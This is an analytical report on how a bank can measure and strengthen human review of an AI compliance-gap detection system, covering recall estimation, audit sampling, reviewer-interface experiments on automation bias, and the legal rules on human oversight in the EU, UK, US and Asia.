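The 47 omissions were discovered only because the institution was still doing the same work by hand. Of these, 37 came from Basel III amendment chains or implicit MiFID II duties, and Guo and colleagues don't explain the other ten.

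Implicit duties and obligations with three or more references accounted for 64% of the missed gaps in the test set. Another 21% came from national differences, where a policy falls short only under one country's version of the rule.

These percentages describe 17 full gaps that the system mislabelled, not all of which were omissions. It also mislabelled 23 partial gaps. The test's figures for "compliant" verdicts imply that the system passed fewer than half of these 40 gaps as compliant. It reported the others as the wrong kind of gap, so an analyst would still have seen them.

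A trigger based on the source text can reach some omissions because it can select "compliant" results, which the severity-based versions of the rule cannot. If no update in the trial led to more than one flagged gap, about 8,600 updates led to none. If 11% of those had three or more references, a rule based on references alone would add about 240 reviews a month, or 59 hours at 15 minutes each.

If 29% of the 47 omissions were in that group, as in the test set, analysts would find one omission for about every 70 results they read, assuming they recognized each one. This would take 17 hours per omission, compared with 46 hours if they chose results at random. The reference count is therefore more useful for checking "compliant" results than for narrowing the review of severe gaps, although it would still miss most implicit duties.

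### Estimating the gaps that nobody found

Neither the system nor the manual process finds every gap, but comparing their results gives an estimate of how many both missed. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and count how many in the next catch are marked.

In the trial, the system found 1,127 confirmed gaps. The manual process found 1,103 of these, or 97.9%, and 47 others. If the manual process also found 97.9% of the gaps that the system missed, the system missed 48 in total, including one that the manual process missed too. The system's recall is then 1,127 ÷ 1,175, or 95.9%.

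The statistical margin of error is only about two gaps. But the calculation assumes that the two processes are independent, so that a gap the system misses is no harder than any other for a person to find. Without that assumption, the 47 known misses could be a much smaller share of the total:

| Share of the system's misses that people find | System's misses in total | Missed by both | System's recall |
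|---|---|---|---|
| 97.9% | 48 | 1 | 95.9% |
| 90% | 52 | 5 | 95.6% |
| 75% | 63 | 16 | 94.7% |
| 50% | 94 | 47 | 92.3% |
| 25% | 188 | 141 | 85.7% |

Guo and colleagues tested this assumption only down to 90%, but there are reasons to consider lower values. People also tend to overlook duties that a text only implies. The manual team may have seen what the system had flagged, which would explain why the two agreed so closely. If so, the 97.9% doesn't measure how well people find gaps without that help.

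Guo and colleagues argue that shared blind spots are limited because the system's confidence correlated only weakly (0.18) with how hard the gaps were for people to detect. With 47 cases, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.4. More importantly, people had found all 47 gaps, so the sample contains none that both people and the system missed.

Other figures in the paper suggest that the system missed more gaps than reported. In live use, "compliant" verdicts had a recall of 96.1%, so the system raised false alarms on 3.9% of compliant cases. If the trial's 116 false alarms are that 3.9%, the system correctly passed about 2,860 cases. The precision of "compliant" verdicts was 94.8%, so the system would also have wrongly passed about 157 real gaps, more than three times the 47 reported. Its recall for real gaps would then be 88%, not the reported 96%. Guo and colleagues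 don't explain how they calculated the 96.1% and 94.8%, which may come from a sample with a different mix of cases, but they need to reconcile them with the reported 96%.

Researchers have used related estimates to decide when to stop a document search. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) compares rules based on the best estimate of the number of relevant documents with more cautious rules based on its 95% confidence interval. A bank should be cautious too, but it would also have to allow for shared blind spots, which the margin of error in the calculation above does not include.

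### Sampling what the AI passed

Lawyers have a more direct method, the elusion test. In large American lawsuits, each side must hand over relevant documents from collections often too big to read in full. Software ranks the documents, people read those most likely to be relevant, and the rest go into a discard pile. An elusion test checks a random sample of that pile for relevant documents. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) defines elusion as the proportion of unreviewed documents that are relevant.

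For a compliance system, the discard pile is the set of results that report no gap. An analyst reads a sample of them against the law and the bank's policies, and the department calculates:

estimated omissions = results with no reported gap × share of the sample that contains a missed gap

recall = confirmed gaps ÷ (confirmed gaps + estimated omissions)

The legal industry came to favor a sample size of 2,399, which gives the elusion rate a margin of error of two percentage points. Across 8,600 results, that margin amounts to 172 gaps, enough to lower the system's recall from 96% to 84%. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticizes the use of such margins to suggest that recall estimates are equally precise.

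When omissions are rare, the margin is usually narrower than two points. A sample of 2,399 results from the trial's discard pile would contain about 13 of the 47 known omissions, and finding 13 would put recall between roughly 93% and 98%. But at 15 minutes per result, checking the sample would take 600 hours.

A low elusion rate can also accompany poor recall. In June 2026, the law firm Redgrave published a comparison of two ways to review about 45,000 documents from the opioid litigation. Keeling's *Results Are In* summarizes the study, which he co-wrote. Only 3% of the documents that a conventional team and its software treated as irrelevant were relevant, but the team had found only 64% of the relevant documents. The elusion rate was low despite the poor recall because few documents in the collection were relevant.

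The team's elusion test had suggested that it found 100% of the relevant documents. Cameron explains in *Gen AI TAR* that the test sampled only documents nobody had read. It therefore could not detect relevant documents that reviewers had read and wrongly rejected. A compliance department has the same problem when analysts reject real gaps. If half of the trial's 116 rejected findings had been real, the share of real gaps that the system flagged and the analysts confirmed would fall from 96% to about 91%.

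The remedy is to sample the confirmed and rejected findings as well as the discard pile. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article from an association of e-discovery specialists, gives an invented example in which an elusion test, which samples only the discard pile, puts recall at 76%. Sampling all three groups puts it at 37%, mostly because reviewers had wrongly rejected many relevant documents. The article cites two large American cases, one over Uber and one over insulin prices, in which courts refused to accept an elusion test alone. Its author, Douglas Forrest, has advised plaintiffs' lawyers in both.

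The people who check the sample must also judge it independently. Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024) warn in *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* that recall estimates mean little when the same decisions train the system and test it. An analyst who knows that everything in the sample has already passed may expect to find nothing. Even a blind check by an expert is imperfect. In the Redgrave study, the expert whose judgements served as the answer key later reviewed 151 documents again, this time with the AI's reasons in view, and changed ten from irrelevant to relevant. Cameron points out that nobody tested whether those changes were correct or the AI had merely persuaded him.

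### What a 5% audit would find

Guo and colleagues plan a random 5% audit once people review fewer of the system's outputs. If the audit sampled from all the results with no reported gap, it would select about 430 over four months. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them would take about 27 hours a month. On average, the sample would include two or three of the 47 known omissions.

A random sample of 5% of the results would have a 14% chance of including at least one of the three Critical omissions (1 − 0.95³). If analysts recognized 60% of the omissions they read, the chance of finding a Critical one would fall to about 9%. The bank would have to read about 21% of the results to have an even chance of including one.

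Small audits also give rough estimates. If the audit found two omissions, the best estimate of the total would be 40, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 5 to 144. The system's recall could be anywhere from 89% to more than 99%. An audit of this size can show that a system has started to miss many gaps, but it can't confirm a recall of 96%.

The planned audit may not find any omissions. The paper limits it to "low-severity outputs", and a "compliant" result has no severity. Read literally, the plan covers only reported gaps with a low grade, so it would miss all 47 omissions.

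A bank can find more omissions with the same number of reviews if it concentrates on areas where they are common. Basel III accounts for about 28% of the text, so it might supply 2,400 of the 8,600 results. If the bank spent all 430 reviews on those results, it would cover about four of the 23 omissions from amendment chains. A random audit of the same size would cover two or three of all 47 omissions. But the bank would learn nothing about implicit MiFID II duties, so it should keep part of the sample random across all the results. When it calculates recall, it must also weight each result according to its chance of selection.

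### Searching again with another AI

Another AI system can check every "compliant" result for far less than a person would cost. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) tested how well such systems complement each other. He planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers by changing or deleting text, then ran the papers through several language models and two commercial review tools.

The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 of the errors and the worst found 30. Together, the systems found 93. Running the same model three times found nothing new, so the improvement came from combining different systems. All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged the omission.

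Litvak used a language model to decide whether each review comment matched a planted error, and checked only some of its decisions by hand. Litvak also didn't measure false alarms, so a system could improve its score by raising more objections. The task was in one respect harder than finding a compliance gap, because the systems needed background knowledge of what a psychology paper should contain, while a compliance system can compare the policy with the law. That advantage disappears when the law only implies a duty, or when the software never extracts it. A second model that receives the same list of obligations will then probably miss the same omissions as the first, so at least one check should start from the full source text.

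### Sending people to cases with no flag

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, the November 2026 simulation of checks on American food benefits, shows more clearly how it helps to have people search where the AI reported nothing. The simulation used real records of payment errors but made assumptions about how well AI and reviewers would find them. AI could flag a wage that didn't match the applicant's pay slip, but not income from a job the applicant had never mentioned, because the file contained no sign of it.

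The simulation covered 27 jurisdictions whose payment error rates were at least 6%, the level at which new federal rules will make states pay part of the benefit costs. When reviewers checked only the AI's flags, 19 jurisdictions got below 6%. Even when the AI flagged every error visible in the files, the number rose only to 21.

In the combined method, reviewers first checked the flags and then searched unflagged cases, starting with those that a statistical model rated most likely to contain an error. This brought 26 jurisdictions below the threshold. Ordinary searches guided by the statistical model alone brought 25 below it, but typically took about seven times as much effort as the combined method where both succeeded. A bank could likewise check the reported gaps first, then the "compliant" results, ranked by references, type of document and past omissions.

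The simulation probably overestimates how many errors the ordinary searches correct. It assumes that each search has a 50% chance of correcting every error in the part of the case it covers, including errors from income that the applicant never reported. But a reviewer who reads the same file as the AI has no better evidence of an undisclosed job, and would need another source, such as the employer, to find one. In compliance work, a person who reads only the passages that the AI retrieved has the same disadvantage.

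The combined method brought every jurisdiction below 6% except the District of Columbia, which missed the target partly because reviewers who had checked the flags in a case didn't search it for other errors. When reviewers in the simulation could also search the unflagged parts of those cases, all 27 jurisdictions reached the target, though usually at a higher cost. A compliance update can also contain several duties, so an analyst who confirms one reported gap may still need to check the update for gaps the AI missed.

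## How to set up the review so that it finds more errors

How many errors an analyst finds depends partly on choices the bank makes: what the analyst sees and in what order, how much work it takes to disagree, and who reads the finding next. Most experiments on these choices used paid online participants rather than compliance staff.

### Source text or an explanation

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) asked 162 people to check answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three passages that best matched each answer, and a third saw an explanation written by a language model.

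| Shown beside the answer | Seconds per correct judgement | Overall accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 85.7% | 71.5% | 74% | 9% |
| Three passages | 33 | 83.1% | 64.7% | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25 | 80.8% | 86.5% | 40% | 2% |

The last two columns can be calculated from the others. If 30% of answers are wrong and people catch a share d of those, accuracy minus acceptance equals 0.3 × (2d − 1). For the explanation group the difference is −5.7 points, so d is about 40%. This low catch rate doesn't show in the group's overall accuracy because most answers were right, and the group accepted nearly all of those.

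The researchers told the explanation group that a different AI would check each answer, but they had instructed the model to justify the answers, and it only sometimes objected to wrong ones. The full article helped most with answers that listed or summarized several points, and those answers are closer to compliance findings. On short facts, such as where a study took place, the groups were about equally accurate.

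Analysts who see the full text also reject more correct findings. If these rates held for 1,000 findings of which 93 were wrong, analysts with the full text would catch 69 errors and reject 83 correct findings, while those with an explanation would catch 38 errors and reject 17 correct findings. A wrongly rejected gap becomes an omission, so a bank that shows the full text should send rejected findings to a second reader instead of closing them.

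In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested nine ways to help people fact-check sentences written by Google's Gemini, focusing on the 280 sentences their AI fact-checker was least confident about. Showing people search results with quoted evidence raised their accuracy from 71% to 79% where the AI's verdict was right, and did not lower it where the verdict was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85% where the AI was right, but made people less accurate than they were without help where it was wrong. Those effects cancelled out, and only the search results and evidence on their own produced a significant overall gain.

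Even that gain disappeared in a later round, when more experienced participants did no better with the evidence than without it. A display with the verdict, reasoning and confidence made them less accurate. Compliance analysts are also experienced readers, so a bank should test its review screen on its own staff and repeat the test as they improve.

The source text should also be open on the screen rather than behind a link. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people judging an AI's fact-checks could click to read its evidence. They did so less often when they had a written explanation, although they went back to the evidence when the explanation seemed weak (results reprinted in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, 2026).

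### A layout for three references

An ordinary gap report is a paragraph with citations at the end, so the analyst has to work out which provision supports which sentence. Ju and Lee make the model file every claim under one rule. Here is how the Critical finding on bank liquidity from the ComplianceNLP trial could look in that form, using the document numbers that Guo and colleagues give:

| Text open on the screen | Claim filed under it | What the analyst checks |
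|---|---|---|
| d424, paragraph 50 (the source) | Central bank reserves count in the top class of assets only under certain conditions | Whether the paragraph sets those conditions for this ratio |
| d295, paragraphs 28–31 | The policy still uses these older criteria | Whether the criteria match the policy's wording |
| Capital Requirements Regulation, Article 412(1) | The policy ignores the EU version of the rule | Whether the article adds a duty for this bank |
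| d424, paragraph 52 | Drawing on the reserves under stress needs the supervisor's approval | Whether approval is a condition or only an option |
| d424 and d295 together | The first document replaces the criteria in the second | Whether either document supports this |
| Internal policy, section 12.2 | No clause covers the new conditions | Whether another section or policy does |

The last two rows go beyond Ju and Lee's format. A claim that one document replaces another does not belong under a single rule, and checking a claim that the policy lacks something requires searching the bank's own documents.

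With a 35-billion-parameter model, filing claims by rule raised the share of correct citations from 57% to 68%. It also lowered the share of needed provisions that the model cited from 56% to 54%, and with a smaller model from 51% to 47%. Ju and Lee accept that loss because they consider an invented citation more dangerous than a missing one. But a reviewer has no row to check for a provision the model left out. So the screen should list every citation that a plain text search finds in the source, with an empty row for any without a claim. Ju and Lee scored the model's output and didn't test whether the layout helps people find errors.

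### A first judgement without the AI

A bank can hide the AI's verdict until the analyst has recorded a judgement. Jain and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which this reduced over-reliance, but they didn't test it themselves.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) gives another reason to delay showing the AI's verdict. People declined to judge 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. Paying them for accuracy raised the rate with advice only to 7%. Among unpaid participants, the share of correct answers was 27% without advice and 7% with it, as one would expect if people adopted wrong advice. An analyst who doesn't know whether a clause satisfies a duty should be able to record that before seeing the AI's answer.

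Hiding the AI's verdict achieves little if the analyst can guess it, and when only reported gaps go to review, the analyst knows the AI found a gap. The bank would have to mix in results the AI judged compliant, which could also serve as its audit sample for omissions. Judging a case properly before seeing the verdict also takes longer, perhaps close to the 47 minutes of the manual process, so it suits severe findings better than routine ones.

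The evidence on confidence scores is mixed. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment on house prices in which showing a model's confidence helped people decide when to trust it. In another, on predicting diabetes, combining explanations with guided reflection reduced over-reliance. In the experiments by Jain and colleagues, people who saw a verdict with a confidence score did worse than unaided people when the AI was wrong, while a verdict alone did no significant harm. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) cites a study in which people relied too much on the model's answers to the questions it was least confident about. Banks can still use the score to decide which findings to review, without showing it to the analyst at the start.

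### The effort of agreeing and disagreeing

In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, people made fewer corrections when they had to type in the right value for each one. A review form should therefore let an analyst reject a finding first and explain the fault later, or leave the explanation to someone else. It could also ask for a reason when the analyst agrees. If giving that reason took two minutes per finding, the roughly 93 severe findings a month in the ComplianceNLP trial would need about three more hours of review a month. We still need to test whether asking for reasons would improve detection.

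The wording of the request matters because people can easily give a reason that proves nothing. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident but missed hidden defects. They ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal a particular fault. In compliance, confirming that the cited article exists is a generic check. It is better to ask the analyst what the policy would have to contain for the finding to be wrong, and where they looked for it.

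### Planted errors and feedback

Airport security has long used planted errors to keep people alert. Screeners rarely see a real bomb or gun, which makes them more likely to miss one. Many airports therefore project stored X-ray images of weapons onto the images of real bags. Screeners learn whether they caught each one, and the airport records the share they catch. This share is usually 80% to 90%, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they resume work.

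The test depends on realistic images. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 test images. The screeners judged that 34% had a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through a shoe, or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The rate was 8% for weapons projected onto bags and 65% for those projected onto loose items in a tray. Screeners could learn to spot the flaws instead of the weapons, and their scores would then overstate how well they find real weapons.

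A bank has the same problem if its planted errors are crude. It can build better ones from mistakes its AI has made, such as citing a neighbouring provision, dropping a condition or marking an inadequate policy as compliant. Reviewers' performance on these errors is weak evidence of how well they catch other kinds. The bank also needs a reliable way to withdraw each planted finding before it leads to a policy change.

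Planting errors also makes them less rare. If 93 findings contain about nine errors and the bank adds ten more, the share of wrong findings rises from about 9% to 18%.

In the ComplianceNLP trial, analysts accepted fewer outputs unchecked after the team introduced planted errors, confidence scores and accuracy reports. But no group worked without these measures, so nobody can tell which of them helped. They may even have counteracted each other, since the planted-error exercises taught analysts to doubt the system and the accuracy reports were meant to build trust in it.

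Estimating the detection rate from planted errors is simple. If analysts catch 14 out of 20, the estimate is 70%. A standard formula for the 95% interval of a share p measured on n cases is

(p + 1.92/n ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + 0.96/n²)) ÷ (1 + 3.84/n)

With p = 0.7 and n = 20, this gives an interval of roughly 48% to 85%. Catching 56 out of 80 also gives an estimate of 70%, but with an interval of 59% to 79%. Twenty planted errors a month can reveal a collapse in attention but not a fall in the catch rate from 70% to 60%, and split among twelve analysts they are too few to rate anyone individually. At 15 minutes each, they take five hours a month.

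The tests should also record how many correct findings analysts reject. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, combine the two rates in a standard measure of sensitivity:

d′ = z(share of wrong findings rejected) − z(share of correct findings rejected)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. An analyst who rejects 70% of wrong findings and 10% of correct ones scores 1.81. One who rejects 85% of wrong findings and 30% of correct ones scores 1.56. The second analyst catches more errors but is worse at telling wrong findings from correct ones. Measuring this difference takes a large test. In an example by Gan and Gan, the standard error is about 0.25 even with 100 wrong and 100 correct findings, which is as large as the difference between these two analysts.

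### Who should read the finding

Expertise helps reviewers find errors, but experts still miss many. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and lay people judged tutoring tasks with labels from an AI. When the label was wrong, tutors also gave the wrong answer 66% of the time, and lay people 76%. When people saw the AI's reasoning without highlighted passages, the two groups didn't differ significantly. Reviewers also need the authority to reject a finding without asking the manager who wants it closed.

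Analysts can lose skill if the AI does most of the searching. Gan and Gan cite an observational study of colonoscopies done without AI. The share that found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI assistance became routine, though changes in patients or effort could also explain the drop. American nuclear regulators guard against loss of skill by requiring reactor operators to work at least five 12-hour or seven 8-hour shifts per quarter to keep their active status. A bank could similarly give each analyst a few updates a month to handle without the system, with errors planted in some of them.

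A second reader adds most when the two readers miss different errors. In each row of this invented example, one reader alone catches 60% of errors:

| How hard the errors are | Two readers together catch |
|---|---|
| Each reader has a 60% chance of catching any error | 84% |
| Half are easy (90% chance) and half are hard (30%) | 75% |
| Both readers see the same 60% and neither sees the rest | 60% |

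The last row is plausible if both readers learned the rule from the same internal guide, or if both see only the passages that the AI retrieved. The bank should therefore pair people with different knowledge, such as a specialist in the regulation and someone who knows the business, and hide the first reader's decision from the second. If either objects, the finding should go to a third person. Using two readers also produces more false objections. If each wrongly rejects 5% of correct findings, almost 10% of correct findings will draw at least one objection.

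An AI can also check the finding before a person does, but AI checkers vary widely in how many errors they catch. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in scientific papers and found detection rates from under 5% to 91%, depending on the system and the type of error. The 91% included a result from a coding agent that wrote and ran its own numerical checks. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker found 60% of 90 planted mistakes, and people confirmed 83% of the problems it reported in a separate set of papers. It did worst on mistakes in cross-references, at 54%, although the sample was too small to show that these are harder to find. Before relying on a checker, a bank should test it on errors the bank has planted.

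A weak checker can do more harm than good if its approval makes people careless. Suppose that an analyst alone catches 60% of errors. If the checker finds 30% and its approval lowers the analyst's detection rate on the rest to 40%, together they catch 58% (1 − 0.7 × 0.6). The explanation group in the experiment by Irons and colleagues shows that such a drop is possible. The bank can withhold the checker's approvals and pass on only its objections, phrased as questions about particular sentences. The checker should also do its own search of the law because, as Gan and Gan point out, a person and a second model can both rely on the same wrong reference material. Its instructions should not stress that errors are rare, because the AI reviewer in Lijo's experiment checked far less when told this.

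### Limits that don't depend on judging content

All these measures fail if analysts have too little time for each finding. Naito proposes to protect review time with rules that need only counting, so that no one has to decide in advance whether a submission is good. *Flow-by-Flow* first estimates the work in each submission from features such as its length and number of references. It divides each count by the median for the field and raises any result below 1 to 1, so that a short text can't cancel out a long list of references. It then multiplies the results, with optional weights. An obligation with twice the median length and three times the median number of references scores 6.

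The institution caps weekly review hours below the workload at which error rates start to rise, and checks the cap by planting errors for reviewers to find. Work left unfinished at the cap waits, and a submission counts as complete only after a review of the required depth. Submissions with high scores, or from people who have used up their allowance, must meet an extra requirement. In Naito's example, a person with verified identity must spend hours waiting for each of these submissions.

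The evidence comes from a simulation. Across 100,000 sets of assumed conditions, the full design delayed overload by a median of three years compared with only adding review capacity. This advantage disappeared in most cases if submitters learned to get around the score within about six years. Naito had no data on real reviews, and nobody has tested the combined score against actual review times.

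Unlike the patent offices and journals that Naito has in mind, a bank controls its own inflow, so it does not need a waiting room. The cap is still useful because, when the queue grows, it forces the bank to hire or to slow the system's expansion instead of shortening each review. The score estimates how long a review will take, not whether the finding is wrong, so it could help to plan analysts' time once the bank has compared it with its own records.

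### The liquidity finding, step by step

Nobody has tested the following procedure as a whole. It applies the choices above to the Critical finding with three references, on the assumption that the system issued the document numbers that Guo and colleagues printed.

1. The system holds the finding, and the bank's 24-hour deadline starts. A coordinator assigns it to an analyst who knows liquidity rules, did not write section 12.2 of the policy and has the authority to reject the finding.

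2. The analyst reads paragraph 50, the three references and section 12.2, with the verdict, severity grade and confidence scores hidden. They write down who must do what and under which conditions, then record whether the policy satisfies the duty fully, partly or not at all, or that they can't tell. Here the analyst would notice that neither d424 nor d295 is the liquidity standard.

3. The screen shows the AI's claims one row at a time, and the analyst marks each as supported, unsupported or unclear. The claim that d424 replaces the criteria in d295 fails.

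4. The analyst looks for the right source, apparently the 2013 liquidity standard, and compares the policy with that text. They also search the bank's other treasury policies for rules on central bank reserves, since a clause elsewhere could mean that there is no gap.

5. An AI checker from another developer, using its own search, raises any objections as questions, and the analyst answers each one.

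6. The analyst chooses to confirm, correct, reject or refer the finding, and quotes the sentences of law and policy that decided it. If the gap is real, they correct its citations and the recommended action. The AI had advised the bank to adopt the criteria in d424, so a simple approval would have put the wrong document into the policy.

7. A second reader repeats steps 2 to 4 without seeing the first decision. If Critical findings are as common among flagged gaps as among the missed ones (3 of 47), there are about 20 a month, and a second reading of 47 minutes each takes about 16 hours. If the readers disagree, a senior lawyer decides.

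8. The head of treasury receives the result within 24 hours. If the review is still open by then, the finding goes up marked "unconfirmed", and the policy stays as it is until the review is complete.

9. The bank stores both readers' first judgements, the final decision and the time taken. If someone later establishes the right answer, it can count how often the AI's verdict led an analyst to abandon a correct judgement.

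## What the law requires and when review can be relaxed

The main laws on AI do not require a bank to give every Critical finding two separate readings. Most legal duties to involve a person protect individuals from decisions about them, such as a refused loan, while a compliance finding is a statement about a policy. A bank that requires analysts to check these findings is therefore mostly following its own internal rule.

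| Law or guidance | What it covers | A tool that only compares rules with policies |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk uses on the act's lists | Outside |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with serious effects on a person | Outside |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | The same kind of decision, under looser rules | Outside |
| US guidance on model risk | Banks' models, except generative and agentic AI | Language model outside, other parts possibly inside |
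| Singapore's AI guidelines | All AI at financial institutions | Inside, from October 2027 |
| Hong Kong's circulars on generative AI | Human review of customer-facing uses and investment advice | Outside |

### The EU AI Act

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, which the article names. Article 26(2), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, requires the firm using the system to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

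Even for high-risk systems, Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to check each output. The oversight has to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The exception is remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Some police and border uses are exempt from this rule.

According to Bundesnetzagentur's *High-risk AI systems*, a system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain products or serves a listed purpose in one of eight areas. The purposes closest to banking, quoted in Statewatch's *Annex I*, are judging the creditworthiness of individuals and assessing risks and prices for individuals in insurance. The list also includes tools that help interpret the law, but only for courts and similar bodies, so it does not cover a system that interprets MiFID II for a compliance department.

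Voboril's prototype could come under the act if its use changed. If a bank used it on loan applications from consumers instead of companies, its verdicts could become part of a judgement on a person's creditworthiness. The employment area covers systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance, so an AI system that rated a bank's analysts on planted errors might also come under the act. Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* lists four exemptions that can keep some borderline uses from being classed as high-risk, including one for AI that performs only a narrow procedural task.

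These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, came into force six days earlier, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The amending law postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the eight areas and 2 August 2028 for products, but left Articles 14 and 26 and the list of areas unchanged. Most high-risk systems already in use on the relevant date stay exempt until their design changes significantly. Whether a lender that regularly retrains its credit model keeps this exemption will depend on which changes count as significant.

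### Automated decisions about people

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene.

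The EU's Court of Justice gave the main ruling on Article 22 in December 2023, in the *SCHUFA* case. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied a score to a lender that then refused a woman a loan. The agency argued that it had only produced a number and the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. A bank therefore can't avoid Article 22 just by adding an employee who follows the score.

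A compliance finding can also affect customers, since the bank may change its policy in response and then turn some of them away. Article 22 covers those later decisions about individual customers, but not the finding itself, which concerns the policy.

The UK loosened its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026, when the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a shift from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards. Wiggin's *Automated decision-making* gives three conditions for the rules to apply: the system makes a decision about a person, the decision is significant, and no human is meaningfully involved. A tool that compares rules with policies makes no decision about a person, so the rules do not apply to it, whether or not an analyst reviews its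 findings.

The third condition is still useful because it has made lawyers and regulators describe what a real review involves. Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* contrasts a reviewer who has the discretion to alter a decision with one who rubber-stamps it. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* says the reviewer must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance for consultation in March 2026. Its *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organizations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

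A bank could apply the standard in the ICO's *Human review* even to a tool that handles no personal data. The ICO expects reviewers to have suitable qualifications, independence, a manageable caseload and influence over senior decisions. It expects the organization to log each override with the reason, and to write down in advance its sampling method, sample size, accuracy target and how far results may fall below that target. It also suggests "mystery shopping", in which testers give reviewers misleading information to test whether the reviewers' input is meaningful.

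The institution in the ComplianceNLP trial already did some of this by logging disagreements and planting errors. Guo and colleagues don't give an accuracy target or a tolerance, both of which a bank needs before it can decide to review less.

### Guidance from financial supervisors

American bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving" (quoted in American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*). The guidance is not enforceable. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the three agencies that issued it, said banks will face no supervisory criticism for not following it, according to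 Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026).

The guidance leaves out the ComplianceNLP language model that classifies gaps and writes the reports, because that model is generative. The smaller model that extracts obligations and links cross-references generates no text, so a bank could reasonably treat it as covered. The bank might then validate the part that counts references more formally than the part that classifies gaps. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that generative tools still fall under the general expectations for risk management at banks, and that the agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use them.

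The Monetary Authority of Singapore issued guidelines on 7 October 2026 that cover all financial institutions and all forms of AI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The expectations on oversight and risk management systems start in October 2027, and those on controls over an AI system's life cycle start a year later. Simmons & Simmons' *MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026) describes human oversight as one of the life-cycle controls in the 2025 draft. If the final text keeps it there, a bank in Singapore has until October 2028 to show suitable human oversight of a compliance tool. The draft also called for controls proportionate to risk, which would leave the bank to choose which findings people read.

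Hong Kong's two main circulars date from 2024. In August, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority told banks to keep a human in control of decisions during the early stage of any customer-facing use of generative AI. In November, the Securities and Futures Commission told its licensed firms that for high-risk uses, a person must check a language model's output for factual accuracy before it reaches the user. Its examples of high-risk uses are investment recommendations, advice and research for clients. Neither requirement covers an internal tool that serves only the compliance department.

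Older duties apply whether or not a bank uses AI. The EU regulation that contains Articles 54 to 56, from the client suitability example, also requires investment firms to keep a permanent and effective compliance function with enough authority, resources and expertise. A supervisor who finds an open gap can ask why that function missed it, and saying that the AI reported no gap is a poor answer. But the regulation lets the firm decide how to check an AI's findings.

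Outside Singapore, the requirement to review ComplianceNLP's severe findings is the institution's own policy. The institution can revise it without waiting for legislation, but auditors can hold the institution to whatever it has written down, which is awkward because the rule has five different wordings.

### The planned phases

Guo and colleagues describe four phases, beginning with six months of offline development and testing, followed by the parallel run. They planned a third phase for the third quarter of 2026, with "graduated autonomy for low-severity findings", and a fourth for early 2027, when people would review only Critical and Major findings. Their published results end in January 2026, during the second phase.

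The plan for the third phase is hard to interpret. Guo and colleagues call it a shadow deployment, which normally means that software runs on live data without its output taking effect, whereas autonomy means that the output does take effect. If low-severity findings take effect without human review, the phase tests the bank's tolerance for errors as much as it tests the system. If they don't, analysts can compare the system's findings with their own at little risk, and the bank can decide about autonomy afterwards.

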